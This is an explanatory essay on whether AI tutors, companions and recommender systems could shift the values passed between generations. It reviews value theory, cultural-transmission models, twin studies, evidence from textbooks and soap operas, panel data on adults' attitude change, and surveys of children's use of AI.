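# How AI could change the way human values pass between generations

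## What it means for values to be passed on and to drift

Values pass between generations when people come to see certain goals as important because others around them, usually older, already do. Parents are a major source of these values, along with teachers, friends, religious communities and the media. No child copies anyone's values exactly, so the mix of values in a population shifts over time. AI systems now take part in this process by tutoring children, keeping people company, helping draft messages and choosing what appears on a screen. Whether this changes what young people grow up to care about depends on how people pass on values. Researchers use both "value" and "drift" in several senses, which are easy to confuse.

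### Values and the circle they form

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Security, independence and kindness are examples. Attitudes and norms are narrower, because they usually concern a particular action, object or situation. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes an attitude as a like or dislike of anything from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism.

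A family may value obedience over independence in its children. "Children do not interrupt adults" is a norm, a shared rule for one kind of occasion. The father's dislike of the permissive school down the road is an attitude. His choice of the strict piano teacher over the easygoing one shows a preference, which is a ranking of particular options. All of these may follow from the value, but each can change while the value stays the same. The family might start letting children speak up at dinner and still expect them to do as they are told. So a chatbot that talks someone out of supporting school uniforms has changed an attitude, which is weak evidence that it has changed a value.

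Almost everyone values both obedience and independence to some degree, but people rank them differently. Psychologists call these rankings value priorities, and they become apparent when two values conflict. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, which fall into four higher-order groups, and arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

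| Higher-order group | Basic values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | Independent thought and action, new experience |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint, keeping things as they are |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement, partly hedonism | One's own success, status and control |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of other people and of nature |

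Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Someone who chases a promotion, for example, has less time for a friend who needs help. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times. Obedience falls under conformity, which Schwartz describes as subordination to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, while independence falls under self-direction, on the opposite side of the circle. A mother may want her daughter to be both obedient and independent, but when the girl refuses to wear a coat, her mother can reward only one of the two.

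The evidence for the circular model of values is good by the standards of psychology. Hanel and colleagues count replications in more than 80 countries. They also cite experiments in which changing one value shifted its neighbors on the circle in the same direction, shifted its opposites in the other direction, and left values at right angles to it unchanged. An influence that leads a population to value independence more will therefore probably lead it to value obedience and tradition less, even if nobody intended that.

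People can also agree on a value but disagree about what it covers, so a daughter can inherit her mother's devotion to "respect" and mean something else by it. Hanel and colleagues describe a study in which people in Brazil, India and the UK gave concrete examples of 23 values. For equality, some thought of treating all children alike and others of equal pay or ending racism, and it was rare for more than half the participants in a country to name the same example.

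### Three routes from one person to another

Researchers in cultural evolution study how socially learned traits spread through populations, often using mathematics adapted from biology. They call the alternative forms of a trait "variants", such as ranking obedience above independence or the reverse.

A variant can reach a child by three routes. Their names come from epidemiology, as the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission* explains. Transmission is vertical if a girl learns from her parents to put obedience first. It is oblique if she learns from an older person who is not her parent, such as a teacher who rewards awkward questions and so leads her to put independence first. It is horizontal if she changes her ranking because friends her own age tease her for always asking permission.

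The modeling tutorial *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* sets out a very simple version of the vertical route. When both parents hold the same variant, the child adopts it. When they disagree, the child puts independence first with probability ½ + *s*/2, where *s* measures any tilt in its favor. Let *p* be the share of people who put independence first, and let couples form at random. The share in the next generation is then

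*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(½ + *s*/2) = *p* + *s* *p*(1 − *p*).

With no tilt, *p* changes only by chance. With *s* = 0.1 and an evenly divided population, independence rises from 50 to 52.5 percent of the population in one generation. Change is slower when *p* is near 0 or 100 percent, because fewer couples disagree and so fewer children face a choice. It is also slower when people tend to marry those who share their values, and if every couple agrees, the tilt has no effect.

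Horizontal transmission, or learning from peers, can be faster than learning from parents, mainly because a child has only two parents but can have many friends. In the textbook chapter's simulation, a learner has a 10 percent chance of adopting the favored variant from each peer who holds it. While the variant is still rare, learning from two peers makes it grow by about 20 percent per generation, the same rate as a comparable bias in learning from parents. With five peers, it grows by about 50 percent.

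The routes can also work in opposite directions. The tutorial's example is smoking, which parents discourage and friends encourage, but its numbers apply equally well to obedience. Suppose parents' influence favors obedience (*s* = −0.2), one couple in ten pairs up on the basis of shared values, and a child who sees at least one independent-minded peer among five has a 10 percent chance of switching to independence. Neither value takes over, and the share of people who put independence first settles at about 60 percent.

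Generations overlap, so an older cousin could count as an elder or a peer. An AI tutor fits these categories even less well. It belongs to no generation, it learned from text by people of many generations, and the same system may talk to a girl, her teacher and her parents on the same day.

The vocabulary also makes values sound more like germs than they are. Few researchers believe that cultural traits copy themselves as genes do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). Learners recognize a trait, rebuild it for themselves and pass it on if they choose. The same entry reports Fracchia and Lewontin's objection that evolutionary models leave out power relations and the particular histories of groups. That objection has some force for obedience, which children learn partly because parents can punish them. The models are useful more narrowly, for working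 out how small acts of learning add up across a population.

### Four things that "drift" can mean

In one sense, drift is change caused by chance in who gets copied. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, the geneticists Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman brought this idea into the study of culture in 1981. They distinguished it from selection, in which some traits spread because people favor them. If 100 children each copy one adult at random, and the adults are split evenly between valuing obedience and valuing independence, chance alone will typically move the split by about five percentage points. With 10,000 children, it will typically move by about half a point.

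Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, tested this idea on American baby names. In their simulation, most babies took the name of a randomly chosen baby from the previous step, and a small fraction received a new name. The results closely matched the frequencies of the 1,000 most common names in the twentieth century, with a handful very popular and most of them rare. A name could become popular without being better than the others. But names suit the model because the choice of name has few consequences. Even for words and signs, the experiment in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* showed that random copying could not fully account for how quickly variants spread. People defend their values and punish each other over them, so for values, chance is best treated as a baseline for testing other explanations.

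"Drift" can also mean a steady push in one direction, which is close to the opposite. The linguist Edward Sapir (1921), in *Language as a Historical Product*, compared the quirks of individual speakers to waves moving back and forth, and the drift of a language to the tide. He predicted that "whom" would be archaic within a couple of hundred years, whatever grammarians did. This kind of drift can happen even if nobody prefers the outcome. In a model of singing traditions in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, learners pick their teachers at random but forget some of the surprising passages and replace them with more obvious ones. The songs grow more predictable with each generation. This happens even when the singers with the most intricate songs attract the most pupils, because the copying errors have a stronger effect than the pupils' preferences. A family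 rule would weaken in the same way if each retelling made it slightly milder.

A third source of change is adaptation to new circumstances. According to Schwartz, people come to care more about values they can easily act on and less about values they can't. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. But people value security and material well-being more when these are scarce. Hanel and colleagues note that conservation values rose among young Europeans after the 2008 financial crisis. The essay *Our Big Oops* confusingly uses "cultural drift" to mean change that makes a culture less fit to survive.

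People also change their values by thinking about them. A father may realize that he values obedience because he thinks it keeps children safe, then value it less when he learns that it protects them less than he thought. Reasoning can also make a value harder to change. In one experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, participants who had first read and rated reasons for and against the importance of equality were less swayed by a later essay attacking it. People rarely examine their values, so they may be less able to defend them when someone else questions them.

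Suppose a survey finds that the share of parents who put independence first has risen from 40 to 55 percent. Any of these processes could have caused the rise, and several probably contributed. From here on, *value drift* means the total change in the distribution of value priorities in a population, whatever its cause, and *random drift* means only the part that comes from chance in whose values get copied. Neither term implies that the change is bad. Calling it a distortion requires a separate standard, such as whether the change bypassed people's judgment.

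### Machine culture and the three roles of an AI system

The idea that AI could alter this whole process comes, in its current form, mostly from *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). The title is their term for culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that intelligent machines act at the same time on three properties that culture shares with other evolving systems: variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the existence of different traits in a population, transmission is the passing of traits from one individual to another through social learning, and selection is the process by which some traits become more common because more people adopt them. In their examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and the renewed taste for classical ideals changed selection.

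When an AI system comes between people, it can affect which values they pass on by selecting what they see, rewording what they say, or serving as an example to learn from.

Selecting is the oldest of these roles. A mother writes a post about making her children earn their freedom, and a ranking algorithm determines whether ten people or ten thousand read it. Brinkmann and colleagues observe that recommender systems affect which variants survive without adding new ones. They also note that companies often tune these systems to hold attention, which can favor morally and emotionally charged material.

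Values can drift through rewording, as when a mother asks a writing assistant to tidy a post about her children and it changes "I expect them to do as they're told" to "I encourage them to listen." Each edit is tiny, but Brinkmann and colleagues warn that language models can introduce biases from their training text into the writing they revise, and could erode the culture of communities that supplied little of that text.

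An AI system serves as a model, a source of values in its own right, when a boy asks a chatbot whether he has to follow a rule he thinks unfair and learns from the answer how much weight obedience deserves. There is decent evidence that people learn from such sources and pass on what they learn. The quality of professional play in Go barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then jumped after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in which populations ran for five generations, and half of them included three machines in the first generation only. Machine strategies lasted when people would rarely have found them alone but could easily learn and teach them. However, Go players find out whether they won, and a problem-solving strategy earns a score, while the boy gets no comparable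 feedback on whether he has ranked obedience correctly. These results therefore show that people can pass on what they learn from machines, but they provide little evidence about how well values are passed on this way.

*Machine culture* sets out a research agenda and presents its list of possible effects as tentative. Some of those effects would slow change. Chatbots that store and teach what a community knows could reduce what is lost through imperfect learning, and people have already used language models to help revive dying languages. More recent work tends to expect disruption. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that AI is likely to introduce new cultural dynamics as well as speed up existing ones, and extends the question to how value systems themselves evolve. It remains hard to tell which changes AI causes, because schools, laws and other technologies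 change at the same time. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes a way to separate machine-caused change from ordinary change, but only for language.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that AI will distort what one generation hands to the next rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. **Values form largely in youth, through contact with others.** The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterward. The evidence that adults adjust their values to their jobs counts against a strict version of this.
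2. **AI takes a growing share of that contact.** Heavy use is not enough. A teenager who uses a chatbot only to check algebra has not replaced much of what she would have learned about values from a parent or a friend.
3. **AI transmits values differently from people.** The difference could lie in which values it favors, how exactly it copies them or how many learners it reaches at once.
4. **The difference moves a population's values in ways it would have reason to regret.** Surveys and experiments can establish the movement. Whether there is reason to regret it is partly a moral question, and more data will not settle that part.

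## How much parents, peers, schools and media shape values

Children's values resemble their parents' only weakly. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) gave questionnaires to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and to their parents. Respondents rated how much they resembled the person described in each item, such as someone who likes to make his own decisions. The items covered eight of Schwartz's ten basic values. The correlation between a parent's score on a value and a child's ranged from about 0 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

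### Parents and the genes they pass on

Even this weak resemblance may have little to do with upbringing. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) lists four reasons a parent and child might agree: the parent influences the child, the child influences the parent, they share genes, or they live in the same surroundings. A study that only compares parents with children can't distinguish between these.

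Comparing twins makes it possible to separate the effect of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins, like a parent and child, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If upbringing were what made siblings alike, fraternal twins would agree about as much as identical twins, but they agree less. For conformity, the value that includes obedience, the correlation was 0.40 for identical twins, 0.22 for same-sex fraternal twins and 0.16 for a brother and sister. For self-direction, which includes independence, the correlations were 0.38, 0.19 and 0.24, in the same order.

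Because Kandler and colleagues also had data on the parents, they could work out how much parent–child resemblance genes alone would produce. For these two values the formula is

expected correlation = ½ *h*²(1 + *μ*),

where *h*² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, and *μ* is the correlation between the two parents. For self-direction, *h*² is 0.39 and the parents hardly resemble each other, so genes alone predict a correlation of about 0.20. After adjustment for age and sex, the observed correlations ran from 0.12 to 0.24. For conformity, genes alone predict about 0.16, and the observed correlations were all lower than that. This leaves very little for parental teaching to explain.

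The full model splits the differences between children as follows.

| Source of differences between children | Conformity | Self-direction | Average of eight values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| Parents' influence | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap between parents' genes and the home they provide | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Surroundings that twins share, apart from parents | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Experiences that twins do not share, plus measurement error | 62% | 56% | 65% |

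The bottom row is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because it combines the effects of separate friends and teachers, illness, luck and careless answers. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for unreliable answers, the average share for genes rose to 37 percent and the share for unshared experience fell to 50 percent.

The sample was small for this kind of work, but other studies show the same general pattern. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and the environment family members share generally had weaker effects.

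Parents could still matter more than the one percent suggests. A father who praises obedience may win over one twin and provoke the other, and the model counts that as unshared experience. A child with an inborn liking for rules may lead her parents to set more of them, and the model counts the result as genetic. Parents also choose the neighborhood, the church and often the school.

Some parental influence may take decades to appear. Johnson, Mortimer and Heckhausen (2020) studied work values, meaning the kinds of reward people want from a job. Parents' values, measured more than twenty years earlier, matched their children's most closely when the children were in their late thirties. The match was also closer among those facing uncertainty or change in their careers. The researchers call this delayed activation, meaning that people fall back on what they learned at home when they need it.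 Genes could produce a similar delay, so the finding is only suggestive. Still, a study of nine-year-olds can't settle what parents pass on.

### Why heritability leaves room for culture

It is tempting to conclude that if genes explain most of what families have in common, culture can't be doing much. This confuses differences between people with the average of the whole group. Write a child's score for independence as

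*x* = *M* + *g* + *e*,

where *M* is the average for that generation, and *g* and *e* are the amounts by which the child's genes and experiences move her away from it. Twin studies work entirely with *g* and *e*. Suppose a new school system raises every child's score by half a point. *M* rises by half a point, every correlation between relatives stays exactly as it was, and so does heritability. A whole generation has changed its values, and a twin study would show no sign of it.

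In the German study, the researchers removed the gap between generations by adjusting every score for age before they fitted their model. This suited their purpose, but the gap could be large. On a six-point scale, children rated hedonism at about 4.8 and their parents rated it at 3.6, though much of that difference presumably reflects childhood rather than social change. Parents and children also both placed benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom, a similarity that the correlations can't capture. Kandler and colleagues suggest that socialization may help establish this shared order even if it explains few of the differences within it.

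Genes are also a poor explanation for rapid changes in average values, because the genetic makeup of a large population shifts very little in one generation. If the share of parents who put independence first rises by 15 percentage points in twenty years, almost all of the rise must have another cause. So high heritability is compatible with strong cultural transmission, provided the culture reaches most families alike. Heritability estimates also wouldn't capture the effect of an AI tutor that every child in a country used. To detect that effect, researchers would have to compare those children with children in another place or year who didn't have the tutor.

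### Peers and the spirit of the times

Researchers can look for influences from outside the family by comparing children with strangers. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (2014), a review, describes a test in which Boehnke matched each child with an unrelated father, an unrelated mother and another child. The strangers' combined values were as closely related to the child's values as the mother's were, and more closely than the father's. Boehnke attributed this to the *Zeitgeist*, or spirit of the times. The effect was larger when a child's parents disagreed with each other, as one would expect if children then look outside the family for values.

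Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study 1,055 Chinese parent–child pairs in *Family Influence or Zeitgeist?* According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, real pairs were significantly more alike than pseudo pairs, in which parent and child come from different families. Among young people entering adulthood, the resemblance specific to family was weaker for at least some values, including distinction and achievement, on which their views were closer to general social trends.

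Real parents and children share genes as well as a home, so their extra similarity does not prove that upbringing drives development, as the summary claims it does. The Chinese and German results are therefore compatible. The comparison does show that some of the agreement between a parent and child has nothing to do with their being related.

There is less direct evidence on peers. The same 2014 review reports a study of how strongly young people in eight European countries, the United States and Australia felt obliged to their families. Parents' values were strongly related to those of both immigrant and native-born youths. Among immigrants, the values of peers and of other adults from their own ethnic group mattered too. Among the German twins, shared surroundings outside parental influence accounted for 11 percent of the differences in conformity, which may partly reflect friends they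 had in common. But young people choose friends who already think as they do, so a correlation between friends is weak evidence that either changed the other.

### A new textbook in China

Schools and broadcasters allow better tests of influence, because what people read or watch sometimes changes across one region but not others. Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks, in different years. The government said it wanted to shape students' beliefs. Students who started high school just before the change spent all three years on the old course, while those who started a year later spent them on the new one.

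Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, drawn from 29 provinces. They estimated an equation of the form

attitude = year-group effect + province effect + *β* × new textbook + individual differences.

The year-group term removes changes that affected the whole country, and the province term removes lasting differences between provinces such as Beijing and Yunnan. *β* then measures the effect of the textbook, as long as nothing else changed for the same year groups in the same provinces.

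The new course made students more trusting of government officials, more inclined to see China as democratic, and more skeptical of unrestrained markets and unrestrained democracy. The effect on these topics was typically 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the old distribution to around the 56th percentile. Trust in local officials rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

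Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the percentage of students who came to hold the view the government wanted, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all outcomes was 8 percent, and the rate exceeded 20 percent for more than a quarter of outcomes. For comparison, they cite rates of 3 to 8 percent for Fox News and 4 to 5 percent for Serbian radio in Croatia, though three years of examined coursework is much more intensive exposure than a news channel.

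Some evidence suggests that students had not simply learned to give the right answers. Their answers covered the full range of the scale, and trust in banks, foreign investors, nongovernmental organizations and people in general did not rise along with trust in officials. The effects were also just as visible in students who had left school several years earlier. The sample is a bigger weakness, because only 18.6 percent of those invited answered the online survey, and all of them attended one of China's most selective universities. Among 347 nonrespondents who later agreed to fill in a paper version, the effects pointed the same way on 8 of 12 measures.

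It is less clear that the textbooks changed anyone's values. Views about officials, institutions and markets are attitudes rather than values, because they concern particular objects. The questions closest to value priorities asked students to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth. Their answers moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the government wanted, but the change was not statistically significant. The textbooks did not emphasize the environment much, so this result could as easily reflect limited teaching as values that are hard to change. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly either.

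### Soap operas in Brazil

The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy to reduce births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. The share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. The most popular programs were the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of the network Rede Globo. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 of them and found that 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 percent had one.

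Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licenses as political favors. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births before and after the signal arrived. Coverage cut a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent. This 6 percent reduction is roughly the effect two more years of schooling would have. The effect of coverage was larger for poorer and less educated women.

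In a later version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues checked whether Globo had arrived first in places where families were already shrinking. They tracked births for ten years on either side of its arrival and found no decline beforehand. They also have decent evidence that the programs themselves mattered, not just having a television on in the evening. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's *novelas*. Births fell more among women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that relied on imported shows, which viewers did not see as realistic portraits of Brazil, had no significant effect.

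Television can account for only a modest part of the decline in fertility, which was about a third between 1980 and 1991 alone. The census also did not measure values, so its data on births can't show whether viewers' values changed. Many of the scriptwriters opposed the military dictatorship and filled their plots with women's emancipation, individualism and criticism of tradition, so viewers may well have come to value independence more. But they could also have kept the same values and concluded that a small family was now respectable.

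Coverage had no significant effect on births among women aged 15 to 24, but cut them by 8 percent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 percent among those aged 35 to 44. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that the young are easier to influence, because births are a poor test of it. Brazilian fertility fell mainly because women stopped having children sooner, not because they started later. If a 19-year-old decided that two children were enough, her decision would not affect the figures until she would otherwise have had a third.

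### Do adults change for good?

Whether an influence lasts depends partly on the age at which it reaches people, and sociologists have two competing models of this. In the *active updating* model, people revise their views throughout life, and each revision becomes the new starting point:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ.

Here *y*ₜ is a person's answer to a survey question at time *t*, and *v*ₜ is whatever has moved her since the last time. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline, *U*, formed before adulthood. Events push her away from it, but only for a while:

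*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ.

A woman might say in 2006 that children should obey and in 2008 that they should think for themselves. She may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may have reflected a passing mood. It takes a third interview to distinguish these. If she changed her mind, her 2010 answer should tend to match the one from 2008. If her underlying view is settled, her 2010 answer is as likely to match the one from 2006 as the one from 2008.

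Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this logic to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart. They estimated a weight, *φ*, for how much more the second answer helps predict the third than the first does. A value of 0.5 means the two earlier answers are equally informative, as expected under the settled dispositions model, and a value near 1 means people update. Most questions fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 percent of them showed no evidence of updating.

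One of their examples shows how little lasting change this implies. Of 2,259 people asked whether abortion should be legal after a rape, 257 gave different answers in the first two interviews. If all of these switches had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their second answer in the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of having changed their minds for good. Even this was more updating than on the average question.

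A year later the same researchers repeated the analysis with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) treated each question in each of three panels as a separate case, which gave 536 "variable-panels". The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of them and active updating in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. The researchers point out that a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it.

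This work provides limited evidence about values because most of the questions concern attitudes and behaviors, and each panel covers only about four years. A "settled" answer also need not be a firm conviction, since someone with no real opinion who guesses each time fits the model too. The question closest to a value priority, whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, is one of the exceptions. Answers to it show some updating, though only in a small share of people, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may be a reason.

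Longer panel studies give more support to the idea that adults' attitudes and values change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analyzed 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running studies in five countries. He found strong support for lasting change over people's lives, with more varied patterns of change among younger generations. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

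Studies on both sides broadly agree that most adults make few lasting changes in any given period. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the dispute arose because researchers asked whether people change and neglected how much.

Lasting change in individuals doesn't always shift the population average, either. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study in which people's values shifted in predictable ways as they got older. If every generation follows the same path, the average stays the same, apart from the effects of an aging population. The important question for value drift is whether today's 20-year-olds hold different values from those of thirty years ago.

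### Why the young matter more, and when adults do

If most adults return to a baseline, a population's values will change slowly, mainly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Suppose a new influence raises the share of each year's 18-year-olds who put independence first by 10 percentage points, and they keep that ranking for life. If adulthood lasts 60 years, newcomers replace about one-sixtieth of the adult population each year, so the share of all adults who put independence first rises by only 1.7 points in ten years and 5 points in thirty. But it keeps rising for sixty years, and it does not fade when the influence stops. The same 10-point increase among adults with settled dispositions would show up in surveys at once and then disappear.

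The evidence that values are more malleable in early adulthood is reasonable but patchy. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found any updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on most of those the young changed more. For general political outlook and trust in other people, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. Older people changed more on eight questions, including whether aging parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at 20. The survey excluded anyone under 18, so it did not cover the years when most dispositions presumably form.

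Small changes among adults can still add up if they all point the same way. If 1 percent of adults made a lasting switch every two years, all toward independence, the share would rise by 5 points in a decade, three times as fast as in the cohort example. If 60 percent of them switched toward independence and 40 percent away from it, the share would rise by only 1 point. Changes in different directions usually offset each other somewhat, which is a large part of why influence on the young should matter more for lasting drift.

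American opinion on same-sex marriage and legal marijuana changed substantially over the same years. Kiley and Vaisey found that many adults changed their minds about same-sex marriage, a prominent public issue throughout the period. But opinion on marijuana changed mainly because younger generations with different views replaced older ones.

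## AI tutors, companions and media as a new source of values for the young

Most American children now use AI, but few would turn to it first with a personal problem. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026. It found that 86 percent used AI and 24 percent used it every day. Those figures count the AI summaries at the top of search results, so some children may have done little more than look something up. The share who had used a chatbot is a better measure of contact with AI. It was 67 percent overall and 58 percent among 9- to 12-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

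British figures are similar. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a poll for the phone company Vodafone in which 81 percent of 11- to 16-year-olds used chatbots, for an average of 42 minutes a day. Use is lower in poorer countries. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that 38 percent of internet users aged 12 to 17 had tried AI across ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. Those surveys ended in early 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

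### What children talk to it about

Among American children who use AI, 89 percent have used it at least once for fun and 85 percent for schoolwork, the two most common uses. Almost half have asked it for advice about their future, and 37 percent have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. At least once a week, 48 percent of users get help with schoolwork and only 13 percent talk about their feelings.

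Common Sense Media also asked children whom they would go to first for help. For schoolwork, 58 percent would ask a trusted adult and 23 percent a chatbot, though the share choosing a chatbot rose to 38 percent among 16- and 17-year-olds. For feelings and personal problems, 56 percent would go to an adult, 32 percent to a friend and 5 percent to a chatbot. Less happy children were more likely to choose a chatbot for these problems. Among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16 percent would go to one first, compared with 2 percent of the happiest.

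Estimates of how many young people use AI for emotional support vary widely. The lowest is from a survey of students in English schools, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026). The highest is from a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Two other American studies fall in between: the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain and colleagues, 2026).

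| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | English students, mostly 11–18, February–May 2025 | AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teens 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | US adolescents and young adults, November 2025 | Use of chatbots for mental health advice | 19.2% |
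| Common Sense Media | US children 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| JED Foundation, via NPR | US students 9–17, published October 2026 | AI both for schoolwork and for company or in distress | nearly two-thirds |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the survey questions. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count in the JED survey. The English students had to tick mental health support on a list that ran from websites to specialist clinics, and he might well not call what he did mental health support. Some of the spread also reflects growth in use. McBain's team had found 13.1 percent in early 2025, so the share rose by about half within a year.

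### Replacing people or adding to them

Suppose a girl spends two hours a day talking with her parents, teachers and friends, and then starts chatting with an AI for half an hour a day. If she gives up half an hour of videos for it, the AI accounts for 20 percent of her conversation. If she gives up half an hour with people, it accounts for 25 percent. The AI's share grows in both cases, but in the second she also hears less from the people who used to shape her values. Most of her time with the AI may be spent on algebra, though. If only six minutes of it touch on how she should live, compared with 54 minutes of her time with people, the AI accounts for 10 percent of her conversation on that subject.

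Young people spend much more time on other screen entertainment than on AI, so their AI use has room to grow. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a separate survey of 1,211 young people, found that those who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. A typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment. Only 11 percent of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot". Asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4 percent of young people named ChatGPT, while 32 percent of teenagers named YouTube. Most of them seem to treat AI more like a search engine than a friend.

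The English survey comes closest to a direct answer. Of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1 percent had also found support elsewhere, so Okechukwu and colleagues describe AI as a supplement to other help, not a substitute. That description is a little generous, because "elsewhere" includes websites, and 16.5 percent of these students had used only online sources. A student who still talks to her mother may also do so less than before, and asking whether she got any support would not reveal this. But only 52 students out of more than 24,000 had relied on AI alone.

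Other evidence points modestly toward AI replacing human contact. *Living with AI Companions* twice surveyed people who kept using social chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with humans, but that estimated effect was tiny (about −0.02). *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers. About 9 percent of each group discussed AI displacing human contact. The teenagers described it replacing time and confidences with friends, parents and romantic partners, while the parents mostly noticed that their children talked to them less. One parent asked why a child would bring anything to someone who might refuse, when a companion never will. That question is uncomfortable for families that value obedience, because children learn to obey partly by being refused.

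Common Sense Media found that 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than monthly or never. This doesn't prove that AI is replacing human contact, because lonely children may seek AI out. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link between chatbots and poor mental health runs in both directions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change AI access for a randomly chosen group of children and record how much they then talked with people.

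Many parents seem to know little about these conversations. In the ten countries UNICEF studied, only 12 percent of parents had used AI themselves, less than a third of the rate among children. In the Pew survey, 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots, but only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Most young people who take sadness or stress to a chatbot do not tell their parents, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*. Parents who never learn about an exchange can't argue with the views in it, as they could with a teacher's views that their child repeated at home.

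Children now get a substantial share of their help with schoolwork from AI, and have a small share of their conversations about feelings and decisions with it. Unhappy children rely on it most. The help with schoolwork may matter more for values than it seems. A mother who helps with a history essay also reveals what she thinks of the rebels in it, and her son doesn't hear that if he asks a chatbot instead.

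### Tutors in school, and the bans

A few governments have brought AI into schools nationwide. Estonia's AI Leap program began in September 2025 and planned to give about 20,000 upper secondary students free access to AI learning tools and to train their teachers. In December 2025, El Salvador's government and the company xAI announced that they would bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million public school students over two years.

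South Korea moved first, introducing AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in March 2025 that adapted exercises to each student. In August its National Assembly removed their status as official textbooks, which let schools treat them as optional. Software for practising fractions probably has little effect on students' values, but a general chatbot that will discuss anything could have more.

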